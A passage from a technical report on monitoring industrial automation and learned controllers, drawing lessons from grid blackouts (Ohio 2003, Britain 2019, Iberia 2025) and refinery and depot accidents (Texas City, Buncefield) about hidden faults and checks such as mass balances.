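Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* cites similar airline guidelines, which recommend regular manual flying, and connects them with the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The aircraft stalled after its automatic system handed control back to the crew, and investigators listed the lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the causes. US regulators have issued several notices on maintaining manual skills, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*.

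The extra steam a plant uses for manual practice depends mostly on how often the practice is scheduled. On the ENEOS butadiene tower, the learned controller used about 40% less steam than manual control, so an hour of manual operation uses about 1.67 times as much steam as an hour under the learned controller. One manual hour in every eight-hour shift would raise total steam use by about 8%, while one hour a week would raise it by 0.4%. But with ten operators taking turns, one hour a week gives each of them only an hour's practice every ten weeks, and nobody has established how much practice is enough.

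Manual hours also carry risk, since an operator who is out of practice may upset a process that was running well. Managers will therefore schedule them for calm days with an experienced colleague present. This practice maintains basic control skills and confirms that the manual controls still move the valves, but it doesn't prepare operators to take over during a fault.

Operators need to train on a simulator. Bainbridge thought a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators needed a high-fidelity one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also recognised that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator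 training.

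## Incidents in power systems

Grid operators depend on many functions they seldom see at work, and the loss of one can go unnoticed until a disturbance. Between 2003 and 2025 this happened with an alarm system in Ohio, a wind farm's voltage control off the English coast, the fault settings of solar plants in Texas and the voltage support of power stations in Spain. All four were conventional automation, and none of the official investigations names a learned controller as a cause, so the incidents are evidence about AI only by analogy.

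### The North American blackout of August 2003

FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, relied on software that alerted its control room whenever a line disconnected or a measurement left its normal range. On 14 August 2003 the alarms stopped at about 14:14, according to BTW Media, while the grid was still within its limits. The operators received no warning that the software had failed. At 15:05:41, about 52 minutes later, a 345,000-volt line touched a tree and disconnected, and more lines followed over the next hour. The failures then spread to eight US states and Canada, and about 50 million people lost power. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* calls it the largest outage in North American history.

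From a control room, a broken alarm system looks the same as a quiet grid because neither produces alarms. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* attributes the blackout partly to FirstEnergy's lack of procedures for telling operators whether their monitoring tools worked. The company also did not routinely use an effective contingency analysis, which calculates whether the grid could survive the loss of any one line or generator. Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by cutting off power to part of the Cleveland area, but operators who didn't know that lines were out had little reason to do something so drastic.

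The fault left traces. The computers that ran the alarm software broke down about half an hour after the alarms stopped, and FirstEnergy's technicians restarted them without asking the operators whether alarms were arriving again. Other companies also called the control room about odd readings.

The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check. It had a state estimator, software that combines thousands of measurements with a model of the network to calculate the flow on every line. The model still showed a disconnected line as in service, so the calculation didn't produce a usable result. An engineer corrected the model but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on, and MISO went without reliable results for most of the afternoon.

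A separate computer could have exposed the alarm failure within minutes by sending a harmless test alarm every minute and alerting someone if it didn't appear on the operators' screens. Counting real alarms is less reliable because their number depends on how busy the grid is. If a control room normally receives 60 alarms an hour at random times, the chance of ten silent minutes is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so that silence would be a clear warning. With two alarms an hour, the chance is 72%, so the same silence would be only weak evidence of a failure.

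In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the reliability body NERC warned against blaming the software too much. It traced the causes to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and rejected "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. That is fair, since the alarm failure didn't bring down any lines. But without the failure, FirstEnergy's operators would have had about another hour to act, although nobody can know how well they would have used it.

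It can be just as hard to notice that an AI component has stopped calculating. Its last condenser-water setpoint may stay in force, and the display may show 22°C with no sign that the value is six hours old. Operators therefore need to see the time of the last calculation as well as its result, and they need an alarm if the result gets too old.

### The British power cut of 9 August 2019

Grid operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment raises the local voltage by supplying reactive power and lowers it by absorbing reactive power. As Bialek explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026), reactive power can't travel far without causing large voltage differences, so equipment near the problem has to provide it.

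Hornsea One, a wind farm 120 km off the Yorkshire coast, had its own automatic voltage control. Its owner, Ørsted, describes what went wrong in a report included in the *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by ESO, then Britain's electricity system operator.

The wind farm was still under construction but was producing 799 MW when lightning struck a transmission line in Hertfordshire. The voltage at its grid connection dipped, and the wind farm correctly supplied reactive power to raise it. But the control system was poorly damped, so the correction turned into a growing swing between supplying and absorbing reactive power. The voltage inside the wind farm fell from its target of 34,000 volts to about 20,000. At that voltage, the turbines needed more current than they could safely carry to maintain their output, and their protection shut most of them down.

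| Time after the lightning fault | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds | Circuit breakers disconnect the damaged line, as designed |
| 0.24 seconds | Hornsea's turbines begin to shut down |
| 0.35 seconds | Hornsea's output has fallen to 62 MW |
| About 2 seconds | The steam turbine at Little Barford, a gas-fired power station, disconnects |
| About 58 seconds | One of Little Barford's two gas turbines disconnects |
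| About 85 seconds | Staff have shut down the other gas turbine |

The loss of generation lowered the grid's frequency from about 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz. More than a million customers lost power, according to *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, a report by Britain's energy emergencies committee (E3C). All had power again within 45 minutes, but rail delays lasted into 11 August.

Ten minutes before the failure, the grid voltage changed by 2%, and Hornsea's reactive power oscillated before settling. Instruments recorded this smaller oscillation, but Ørsted identified it only during the investigation.

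Ørsted had other warnings. Current News, reporting the findings of the regulator Ofgem, says that the company's earlier modelling had shown problems with the voltage control at the full output of 1,200 MW, and that Ørsted had not shared this with ESO. A software update to fix the problems was due on 13 August, but Ørsted installed it on 10 August, the day after the power cut. Ørsted maintains in its report that nothing had suggested the wind farm would respond to a grid fault as it did.

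In January, ESO had approved voltage tests of Hornsea's reactive power equipment at 20% of capacity. The full-capacity voltage tests were still outstanding on 9 August because the wind farm was not yet complete. It was running at two-thirds of its planned capacity that day, far outside the range of the voltage tests it had passed, so those tests could not have shown how the equipment would respond.

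Engineers could have used small disturbances like the 2% step to measure the damping. If two successive peaks of an oscillation have heights A₁ and A₂, then

δ = ln(A₁/A₂) and ζ = δ/√(4π² + δ²)

where ζ is the damping ratio. At zero the oscillation never dies away, and below zero it grows. Suppose that one month the peaks after a voltage step are 100 and 80 units of reactive power. Then δ is 0.22 and ζ is about 3.5%. If the next month's peaks are 100 and 90, ζ is about 1.7%. The voltage settles both times, and an operator sees nothing unusual, but half the damping has gone.

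Detecting the oscillation requires instruments that take many readings per cycle. A control-room display that updates every few seconds would probably show only the settled value. A 2% step, like any small test, can't establish how a plant will respond to a lightning fault. The small oscillation at Hornsea was a reason to investigate before raising the output further, but it did not predict the shutdown, and ten minutes was too short for a person to find it, study it and act.

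Britain's current system operator, NESO, says it has become better at detecting oscillations of this type since a series of them in summer 2023. Any rise in recorded events since then may be partly due to better detection.

#### Trains that could not restart

The worst rail disruption happened because a software update had removed a fallback. According to a report by the train operator Govia Thameslink Railway, also in ESO's appendices, two types of commuter train shut down their motors when the frequency stayed below 49 Hz for 16 seconds. Under the manufacturer's specification, they should have kept running for short periods down to 48.5 Hz.

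About 60 trains in service stopped. Drivers recovered 27 of them with a reset that took about ten minutes. The other 30 or so had newer software, which no longer let drivers clear a permanent lockout, so a technician with a laptop had to reach each one. Passengers had to leave 23 trains.

Both the low frequency limit and the missing reset were dormant faults. Daily service could not reveal them because trains rarely encounter a frequency below 49 Hz. A bench test that lowered the supply frequency would have revealed the first fault, and repeating the test after the update, with a driver attempting a restart, would have revealed the second. Operators of AI components have the same reason to repeat fallback tests after software changes, including changes that seem unrelated to the fallback.

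### The Odessa disturbances of 2021 and 2022

Solar plants connect to the grid through inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current. Grid operators rely on inverters to ride through faults, which means staying connected and resuming full output after a brief voltage disturbance. On most days no fault is severe enough to test this, so a plant with bad settings delivers as much power as one with good settings.

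On 9 May 2021, a fault lasting a fraction of a second at a power plant near Odessa, Texas, caused solar plants over a wide area to lose about 1,100 MW of output. On 4 June 2022, another fault near Odessa cut generation by about 2,500 MW, including about 1,700 MW of solar power. Neither event caused a blackout. NERC and its Texas regional body found that some inverters tripped on protection settings tighter than the equipment needed, others lost synchronization with the grid's waveform, and some stayed connected but cut their output and took too long to restore it.

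The first event was the clearest warning of the second, and engineers could have inspected the settings that caused it at any time. They could have compared each plant's settings with the grid's requirements, and checked recordings after minor faults for plants whose output dipped more than it should. Simulations would have helped only if they used the settings actually installed.

Having many plants gives little protection if they share a weakness. Suppose a region has 20 solar plants of 100 MW, each with a 5% chance of tripping in a certain fault. If the chances are independent, the region loses more than 500 MW about once in 3,000 such faults. If one shared setting determines whether they all trip, the region has a 5% chance of losing the full 2,000 MW. The average loss is 100 MW either way, so the two cases look the same in reliability figures for individual plants. A company that installs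 the same learned controller at 20 sites faces a similar risk, and should test how all 20 copies respond to one shared disturbance.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain's blackout was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. More than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power, and some parts of Spain were without it for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators. The panel published its final report in March 2026.

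At midday on 28 April, wind and solar plants were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity. Two oscillations passed through the grid in the half hour before the collapse. Investigators traced the first, at 0.63 Hz, to inverter controls in southern Spain. The second, at 0.2 Hz, was a familiar pattern in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe. Operators in Spain and France followed their agreed procedure, reconnecting lines and reducing exports, and the oscillations died away.

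The procedure that damped the oscillations also raised voltages, though they stayed within Spain's limits. It spread the same power over more lines, which reduced the flow on each, and a lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it absorbs. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the oscillations. The oscillations no longer showed on the operators' screens, but the grid had less room to absorb a further rise in voltage.

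ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the sequence that followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
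| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the blackout is complete |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss pushed the voltage up further and caused the next plants to trip. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when the frequency falls, worked as designed in both countries. But engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, and Bialek explains that here it raised the voltage more, because the disconnected customers had also been absorbing reactive power. Blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. The load shedding would have passed a proof test, because the fault was in the choice of events it was designed to handle.

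#### Voltage support expected and delivered

Spain relied on a few conventional power stations to adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed. Only ten were doing so that day, fewer than usual, because one plant had a fire and a replacement could not connect in time. Few of the ten were in the south-west, where most of the solar power was.

| Source of support | What the rules or procedures called for | What happened |
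|---|---|---|
| Conventional generators | Reactive power in line with the reference value at least 75% of the time | Several fell short of 75% |
| Large renewable plants | Reactive power in a fixed ratio to output | Absorption fell whenever output fell, whatever the voltage |
| Shunt reactors | Manual connection by operators | About 58% of capacity was connected at 12:32, with no time to connect the rest |
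| Protection at power plants | Stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on the plant's age | Some plants disconnected at lower voltages |

Science Media Centre España explains that the 75% threshold applies to hourly samples, although Bialek and pv magazine describe generators that delivered less than 75% of the reactive power requested. A generator complies if it matches the reference in 18 hours out of 24. It could miss the reference from 10:00 to 16:00 every day, when solar output is high and the grid most needs help, and still comply. Hourly samples also can't show how fast a generator responds, and the whole collapse took 84 seconds. The rules set no minimum response speed and no financial penalty for falling short.

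The renewable plants' contribution could shrink even when they obeyed the rules. Suppose a solar plant produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If its output drops to 60 MW, it absorbs only 12 units, and the voltage rises because the other 8 are no longer absorbed. A plant in voltage-control mode would have absorbed more as the voltage rose. Portugal already required its larger renewable plants to use this mode, and none of its generators disconnected before 12:33:18. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says that Spain's grid operator had identified the gap and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

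The panel's simulations support the view that a lack of voltage support was decisive. According to Power Magazine, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's.

#### Traces before the collapse

According to pv magazine, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power that the grid required and the amount that generators supplied. Such a display would have been the most direct way to see the problem, because a generator that should absorb 100 units but absorbs only 60 has a shortfall of 40 even when the voltage is normal. A CUSUM on that shortfall could have flagged the generators that persistently fell short, long before the grid depended on them.

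Spain's regulator, CNMC (2026), found signs of non-compliance over prolonged periods, not only on 28 April. UKERC connects this with Britain's experience in 2019, when one lesson was to check more closely whether companies deliver the services in their contracts.

The voltage also gave a warning that morning. The American research institute EPRI found it unusually sensitive to changes in generation, exports and operators' own actions. Operators can track this sensitivity. If connecting a certain reactor normally lowers the voltage by 3 kV and today lowers it by 5 kV, the grid has become easier to disturb, even if the voltage is normal before and after. Operators switch reactors routinely, so the measurement needs no special test, but it must be corrected for load and for which lines are in service, because both affect the normal response.

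Europe's official incident classification scale would not have given timely warning of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a legal blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, shows that none of the oscillations met the scale's criteria. Even the high voltage during the collapse didn't qualify as a voltage violation, because it lasted 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30. This is not a flaw in the scale, which exists for reporting. But a company that judged its grid's health by counting reportable incidents would have found no oscillation problem on the morning of the blackout.

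Other traces are less certain. S&P Global noted that Spanish media had pointed to an earlier incident on 22 April. The panel also found that some large generators had no power system stabiliser and that existing ones provided too little damping. Engineers already test stabilisers by switching them on and off, and these tests could have measured the damping, although better damping alone would not have supplied the missing voltage control.

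#### The panel's recommendations on monitoring

The panel wants grid operators to see their available reserves of reactive power in real time, including how fast those reserves can respond. It also recommends indicators that show when a grid is becoming prone to rapid voltage changes, and more of the high-resolution instruments that can detect an oscillation and locate its source. The trade site Digital Substation reports that there were too few of these instruments to fully reconstruct the oscillations that preceded the blackout.

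Another recommendation is that operators should investigate any unexpected disconnection of a generator in normal operation and correct faulty protection settings. A plant that trips at 430 kV when the grid is not under stress does little harm, but the trip reveals a setting that could contribute to a cascade. Many plants may not experience such a voltage for years, so the panel also wants grid operators to verify protection settings directly.

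Restoration also had hidden weaknesses. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain from local power stations failed, and those areas had to wait for power from their neighbours. The panel recommends realistic tests of these restart procedures at least every three years. In October 2026, the CNMC warned that Spain had never fully tested its restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

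The recommendations are voluntary, but the panel urged regulators to check whether their rules work in practice and to use penalties and incentives, which would address the lack of consequences for generators that fell short.

#### The dispute over responsibility

The panel did not assign liability, and Spanish companies disagree about who failed. Red Eléctrica denied wrongdoing after the report appeared, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. The large utilities blame Red Eléctrica. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the president of their association says Red Eléctrica ran the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of conventional generation and had not acted on repeated warnings about voltage control.

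Both accounts can be partly true. Red Eléctrica decided how many generators to schedule, and the generators' owners were responsible for delivering the support. A continuous record of requested and delivered reactive power would narrow the dispute.

The CNMC has opened more than 100 cases, but it stresses that the cases don't attribute the cause of the blackout to the companies concerned. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that about fifty should close in March 2027 and that Red Eléctrica's case will come last. On 3 December 2026, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the regulator had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements. *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million* (Irigoyen, 2026) reports that the oil company is suing the three utilities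 for €120 million over damage and losses at its refineries, and has named Red Eléctrica as jointly liable.

### What carries over to AI components

The incidents can't be used to estimate how often learned controllers fail. Fitted models played a part in the Winter Storm Elliott incident by forecasting far too little demand, but forecasting models don't act on the grid directly. The incidents are relevant to learned controllers because of how functions went unchecked. Spain's grid operator could not see in real time whether generators delivered the support it requested, and Hornsea ran well beyond the output at which its voltage control had been tested. Both problems could occur with a learned controller, and the same measurements would reveal them.

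Conventional settings are much easier to inspect than a neural network. An engineer can read that an inverter trips at 430 kV, compare it with a requirement of 435 kV and correct it in an afternoon. A neural network contains no such number, because its response to a high voltage depends on all its inputs together. Engineers have to test it on many combinations of inputs instead. With 50 measurements, as in the DeepMind and Trane chiller plants, testing one high and one low value of each would take 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. Engineers can test only a tiny fraction of these, so the choice of test conditions matters more than it does for a fixed threshold.

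The Iberian investigation also shows how hard it could be to establish whether a learned component contributed to a blackout. The panel could not determine why some plants disconnected, partly because their owners had no fault recordings. If one of those plants had used a learned controller, investigators could not have determined whether it was responsible. They would have needed records of the model version, its inputs, the commands it produced and the commands that reached the equipment. Those records would also have to be frequent, because a controller that logs its state every five minutes would have made at most one entry during the 84 seconds in which the grid collapsed.

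## Incidents in process plants

The Iberian grid collapsed in 84 seconds, but in two process plant accidents in 2005, operators had hours to discover that an instrument was wrong. A distillation tower at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, and a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot near Hemel Hempstead, England, both overfilled while the operators' screens showed that they still had room. Both plants used conventional automation, so these accidents, too, are evidence about AI only by analogy.

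### Texas City, 23 March 2005

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes how staff overfilled a 52-metre-tall tower while restarting it after a month of maintenance. The tower separated a petrol ingredient called raffinate into a light and a heavy product. Its level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom and could not measure levels above 2.7 metres.

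The night shift began filling at 02:15. At 03:09 a high-level alarm sounded at 72% of the transmitter's range, as designed. A second alarm, with a separate switch, should have sounded at about 78% but did not. The lead operator stopped filling when the transmitter read 99%, which corresponds to 2.7 metres, but the actual level was 4 metres.

The day shift resumed at 09:51. The operator at the controls believed he had been told not to send heavy product to storage, so he kept the outlet valve closed. His colleagues thought the instruction was about the light product. For more than three hours, feed entered the tower at about 20,000 barrels a day and almost none flowed out.

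As a furnace heated the liquid, the level reading fell from 97% to 78%. The operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, so the reading looked right to him. The second alarm had not sounded, which seemed to confirm it. At 12:41 the pressure jumped because the rising liquid was compressing the nitrogen above it. The crew blamed overheating at the bottom of the tower, which they had seen in earlier start-ups, and vented some gas.

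The operator then opened the outlet valve, and heavy product began to flow at 12:59. This made things worse at first because the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so the contents expanded even as their quantity began to fall. At 13:14 liquid spilled over the top of the tower. Relief valves sent about 196,500 litres towards a drum and stack that could hold 86,200, and liquid shot out of the open stack. Its vapour exploded at 13:20, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

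#### A plausible but false reading

The transmitter worked by weighing a solid body that hung in the liquid. The body seemed to weigh less as the liquid covered more of it. Once the liquid covered it completely, the reading depended only on the liquid's density and did not change if the level rose further.

In tests after the accident, investigators found that a fully covered transmitter would read 100% if the liquid was 0.705 times as dense as water. The hot liquid at the bottom of the tower was about 0.55 times as dense as water. Dividing 0.55 by 0.705 gives 78%, which is what the screen showed shortly before the tower overflowed. So for most of the morning, the "level" on the screen actually measured how hot the liquid was. The data sheet for calibrating the transmitter dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process.

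#### Earlier warnings

Operators had reported before the restart that the transmitter needed repair. Supervisors decided there was too little time and planned to fix it after the start-up. Staff had also reported the second alarm as faulty several times in two years. Maintenance records showed several of the resulting repair jobs as closed, but workers said the repairs were never completed, and one record had no labour or materials charged to it. A glass gauge on the side of the tower, which would have let someone see the level directly, had been too dirty to read for years.

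The day before the accident, technicians were checking the alarms when a supervisor stopped them because the unit was about to start. He then initialled the form to show that the checks were complete.

In 15 of the tower's previous 19 start-ups, the level had risen above the transmitter's range, and in eight of them it had stayed there for over an hour. The level had never gone as high as it did in March 2005, but these start-ups were a broader warning, and BP investigated none of them. Operators had come to treat a reading near the top of the scale as normal, because a low level could interrupt the flow to the furnace and shut the furnace down.

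### A mass-balance check

Liquid that enters a tower and doesn't leave must still be inside. Engineers call this comparison a mass balance, and at Texas City it needed only numbers that the control system already had:

expected level = starting level + (inflow − outflow) × time / cross-sectional area

The feed of 20,000 barrels a day is about 132 m³ an hour. The outflow meter wrongly showed about 4,100 barrels a day, or 27 m³ an hour, although the valve was shut. The tower held 586 m³ over its 52 metres, or 11.3 m³ per metre. According to the displayed flows, the level should have been rising by (132 − 27)/11.3, or about 9.3 metres an hour.

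The table starts at 09:51 and assumes a constant feed. The third column uses only what was on the operators' screens, including the false outflow and a starting level of 2.7 metres. The fourth uses the true starting level of 4 metres and no outflow.

| Time | Transmitter | Balance from displayed values | Balance from true values | Investigators' reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 2.6 m | 16 m | 21 m | 20 m |
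| 11:50 | 2.6 m | 21 m | 27 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 2.4 m | 29 m | 37 m | 43 m |

Even with a wrong starting level and a wrong outflow, the balance gives a level of 16 metres at 11:16, when the transmitter showed 2.6 metres. An alarm on the mismatch would have needed some tolerance, because liquid also fills pipes and heat exchangers during a start-up. With a generous tolerance of 40 m³, it would have gone off after about 23 minutes, at 10:14, three hours before the tower overflowed.

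The balance ignores the expansion of hot liquid, so it falls increasingly short of the true level, and an engineer should treat the result as a minimum. Meter errors also add up over time. An inflow meter that reads 1% too high would create a false surplus of 1.3 m³ an hour, which would use up the 40 m³ allowance in about 30 hours. The calculation therefore has to restart regularly from a verified level.

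The operators had no such calculation. The control system showed the flow into the unit on one screen and the flow out on another. In a similar accident at a refinery in Milford Haven in 1994, operators had pumped liquid into a tower for hours with its outlet closed, and Britain's safety regulator had afterwards recommended displaying mass balances.

A pressure measurement would have provided a second check. Assuming a density of 650 kg/m³, 20 metres of liquid makes the pressure at the bottom of the tower about 130 kPa higher than at the top. The 2.6 metres shown on the screen would add only 17 kPa. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggested instruments of this kind but found that the tower had none.

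A better display might not have been enough, because the operator was running three units and the crew had probably become fatigued by working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The investigators traced these conditions to cost-cutting and weak oversight throughout BP. They also noted that the tower was not designed to shut off the feed automatically at a high level. Connecting the mass balance to such a shut-off would have protected the tower even if nobody was looking at the right screen.

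### Buncefield, 11 December 2005

At Buncefield, operators could not have done the same calculation because they did not always know the flow rate. The depot received petrol, diesel and jet fuel through three pipelines, but staff at the part of the site where the accident happened controlled only one. They could not see whether fuel was flowing through the other two, or how fast.

Tank 912, which could hold 6,000 m³, began receiving petrol from one of those two pipelines at about 19:00 on 10 December. According to the initial report of the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, the flow was about 550 m³ an hour, and a stock check that ended at around 01:30 found nothing abnormal. At 03:05 the tank's gauge stuck, so the level on the screen stopped changing while the tank kept filling.

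The tank's three high-level alarms all took their readings from the stuck gauge. The last defence was an independent switch, which should have closed the pipeline's valves and sounded an alarm. It didn't operate, and petrol began to pour from vents in the roof.

The initial report calculated that the tank was full at about 05:20. *Buncefield*, which the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards, published after the criminal trials, puts the overflow at 05:37. The later time fits the reported quantities better. The flow rose to about 890 m³ an hour shortly before the explosion at 06:01, so roughly 250 m³ would have escaped in the 24 minutes after 05:37, and the regulators report over 250,000 litres. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on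 a Sunday.

#### The gauge and the padlock

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. At other times they called the maintenance contractor, who never found the cause. Staff did not record the failures in the site's defect log, so the operations manager didn't know how frequent they were. Each quick fix restored a normal display, so staff no longer had a reason to investigate.

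The independent switch had a lever for testing, and a padlock was supposed to hold the lever level afterwards. Without the padlock, the lever could drop to a position that disabled the switch. The manufacturer had not explained this, and the contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. They installed the switch without it in July 2004.

Staff tested the switch periodically but left the lever unsecured after each test, so the switch could pass a test and be disabled afterwards. The usual proof-test calculation assumes that a function works immediately after it passes, which was false here. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping.

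Texas City had a similar problem with the alarm on the drum that received the overflow. Technicians tested it every six months by pushing its float up with a metal rod. This tested the switch but not the float, which had a hole and had filled with liquid. Raising the liquid level in the float's chamber, as the manufacturer recommended, would have revealed the defect.

#### What a balance would have needed

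At 550 m³ an hour, a mismatch of 100 m³ between the fuel delivered and the rise in the tank builds up in 11 minutes. An alarm set at that level would have sounded at about 03:16, more than two hours before the overflow. The regulators say later versions of the gauging system could raise this kind of alarm.

But the alarm needs a flow measurement that doesn't depend on the gauge. Buncefield's supervisors could estimate the flow in these pipelines only from how fast the tank was filling. With the gauge stuck, the estimated flow is zero, which matches a level that isn't changing. The depot would have needed a live signal from the pipelines' own meters.

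A simpler rule that needs no flow data could have helped by raising an alarm when the level reading of a tank receiving fuel did not change for ten minutes. It would sometimes give false alarms, because a tank can fill from a pipeline while supplying road tankers, and the two flows may cancel out.

The supervisors also had little chance of noticing the flat line. They had one screen for all the tanks and could fully view only one tank at a time. That night, the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others. The supervisors relied on alarms to tell them when to stop filling, which made the alarms part of ordinary control instead of a safeguard against its failure. The COMAH Competent Authority attributes this partly to work pressure. The depot's throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and supervisors sometimes worked 84 hours in seven days.

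### What a learned controller would inherit, mask or detect

Both accidents combined faults in measurement, control and protection.

| | Texas City | Buncefield |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Level reading followed density; outflow meter showed a flow through a closed valve | Gauge stuck; no flow data for two pipelines |
| Control | Outlet closed by hand while the feed continued | Staff filled tanks until an alarm sounded |
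| Protection | Second alarm seized; no automatic shut-off of the feed | Independent switch disabled; emergency stop button on the screen never connected |

A learned controller that relies on a faulty level sensor receives the same false information as the operators. At Buncefield, the tank had about 1,400 m³ of space left when its gauge stuck, judging by the flow and the time of the overflow. A learned scheduler using that gauge would still have calculated 1,400 m³ of free space at 05:30 and continued filling the tank.

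At Texas City, the outcome would have depended on what the controller was trained to do. The start-up procedure called for automatic level control at 50%. The false reading never fell below 78% before the overflow, so even a simple automatic controller would have opened the outlet, which would probably have prevented or at least slowed the overfill. A controller trained to imitate experienced operators would have learned their bad habit of keeping the reading near the top of the scale, and it would also have relied on the same faulty sensor.

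A model fitted to the tower's earlier start-ups would probably have learned that a high reading drifts down as the furnace heats up. It would then have predicted the false decline quite well, and a CUSUM on the small residuals would not have raised an alarm, because the fault was already in the training data.

Software can also hide a stuck gauge by replacing its reading with an estimate, much as automatic adaptation hid the cold-water fault in the district heating simulation. Buncefield's supervisors did something similar by hand each time they freed the gauge and carried on. Logging every substitution and raising a maintenance request after the second or third would keep the fault visible.

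A learned controller that reads both flows and levels has the data for a mass balance, but training doesn't guarantee that it will use them. Inflow and outflow nearly match in normal operation, so the records contain few large imbalances to learn from. The early models in the DeepMind and Trane trial ignored the plant's settings for much the same reason. Engineers should therefore program the balance as a separate check, which takes one line of arithmetic and doesn't change when the model is retrained. A learned model could improve the check by estimating how much the liquid expands as it heats.

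The protection faults were dormant, so a controller could not have detected them from data recorded while the level was normal. Finding them in time requires a physical test that moves the float or lifts the weight, and someone has to confirm afterwards that the device is back in its working position. An AI component that runs a plant smoothly might make these faults last longer, because the level would reach the switch less often.

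### Why learned-controller failures are hard to count

Both accidents left a detailed public record because they caused explosions, but the events that led up to them were much less well documented. Between 1994 and 2004, the Texas City unit had eight serious incidents involving the drum and stack that overflowed in 2005. Six released clouds of flammable vapour, and the company reported four of those only as environmental events. Three of the eight were not in any database. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had to combine interviews, logbooks, environmental reports and fire department records to reconstruct them.

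Records can omit even vapour clouds, and they are less likely still to include a learned controller that gradually wastes steam or uses up a safety margin, because it causes no release or breakage. Formal reporting also tends to start with serious harm. British regulators had to notify the European Commission of the Buncefield explosion as a major accident, but the 14 earlier gauge failures were not even recorded in the depot's own defect log. Requiring staff to report events is not enough either. BP's procedures required staff to record every event in which relief valves opened to the drum. Pressures in two start-ups since 2003 had exceeded the valves' set point, but neither led to an investigation.

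The way investigators attribute causes makes incidents even harder to count. The Buncefield investigation identified the gauge and the switch as the technical causes and management failures as the underlying ones. If a learned scheduler had been choosing the tanks, investigators could have correctly reached the same conclusions, because the scheduler would have done what its inputs implied. But someone searching a database for AI failures would not find the case unless the investigators had also recorded which software was making the decisions and whether a better design would have detected the stuck gauge.

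Companies that run or sell learned controllers have little incentive to publish their failures. Yokogawa's figures for the Fadhili gas plant and ENEOS's account of its butadiene tower describe successes, and neither gives a count of rejected commands or sensor faults. Research trials can be more informative. The DeepMind and Trane team reported drifting sensors, unusable early models and the occasions when the building's system took control away from the learned controller.

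Because there have been few deployments, a clean record is limited evidence of safety. Suppose learned controllers have run process plants for a total of 200 plant-years with no recorded accident. At 95% confidence, the true accident rate could be as high as 3/200, or 1.5% per plant per year. If investigators recognise the controller's role in only one accident in four, the upper limit rises to 6%. Either rate would be unacceptable for a plant that holds large amounts of flammable liquid.

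Minor events would provide evidence much sooner than accidents would. Companies could pool their counts of rejected commands, sensor substitutions and unplanned returns to the fallback controller. They would need to use common definitions and record operating hours, because otherwise a plant that logs carefully will look worse than one that doesn't.

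## What guidance and law require operators to monitor

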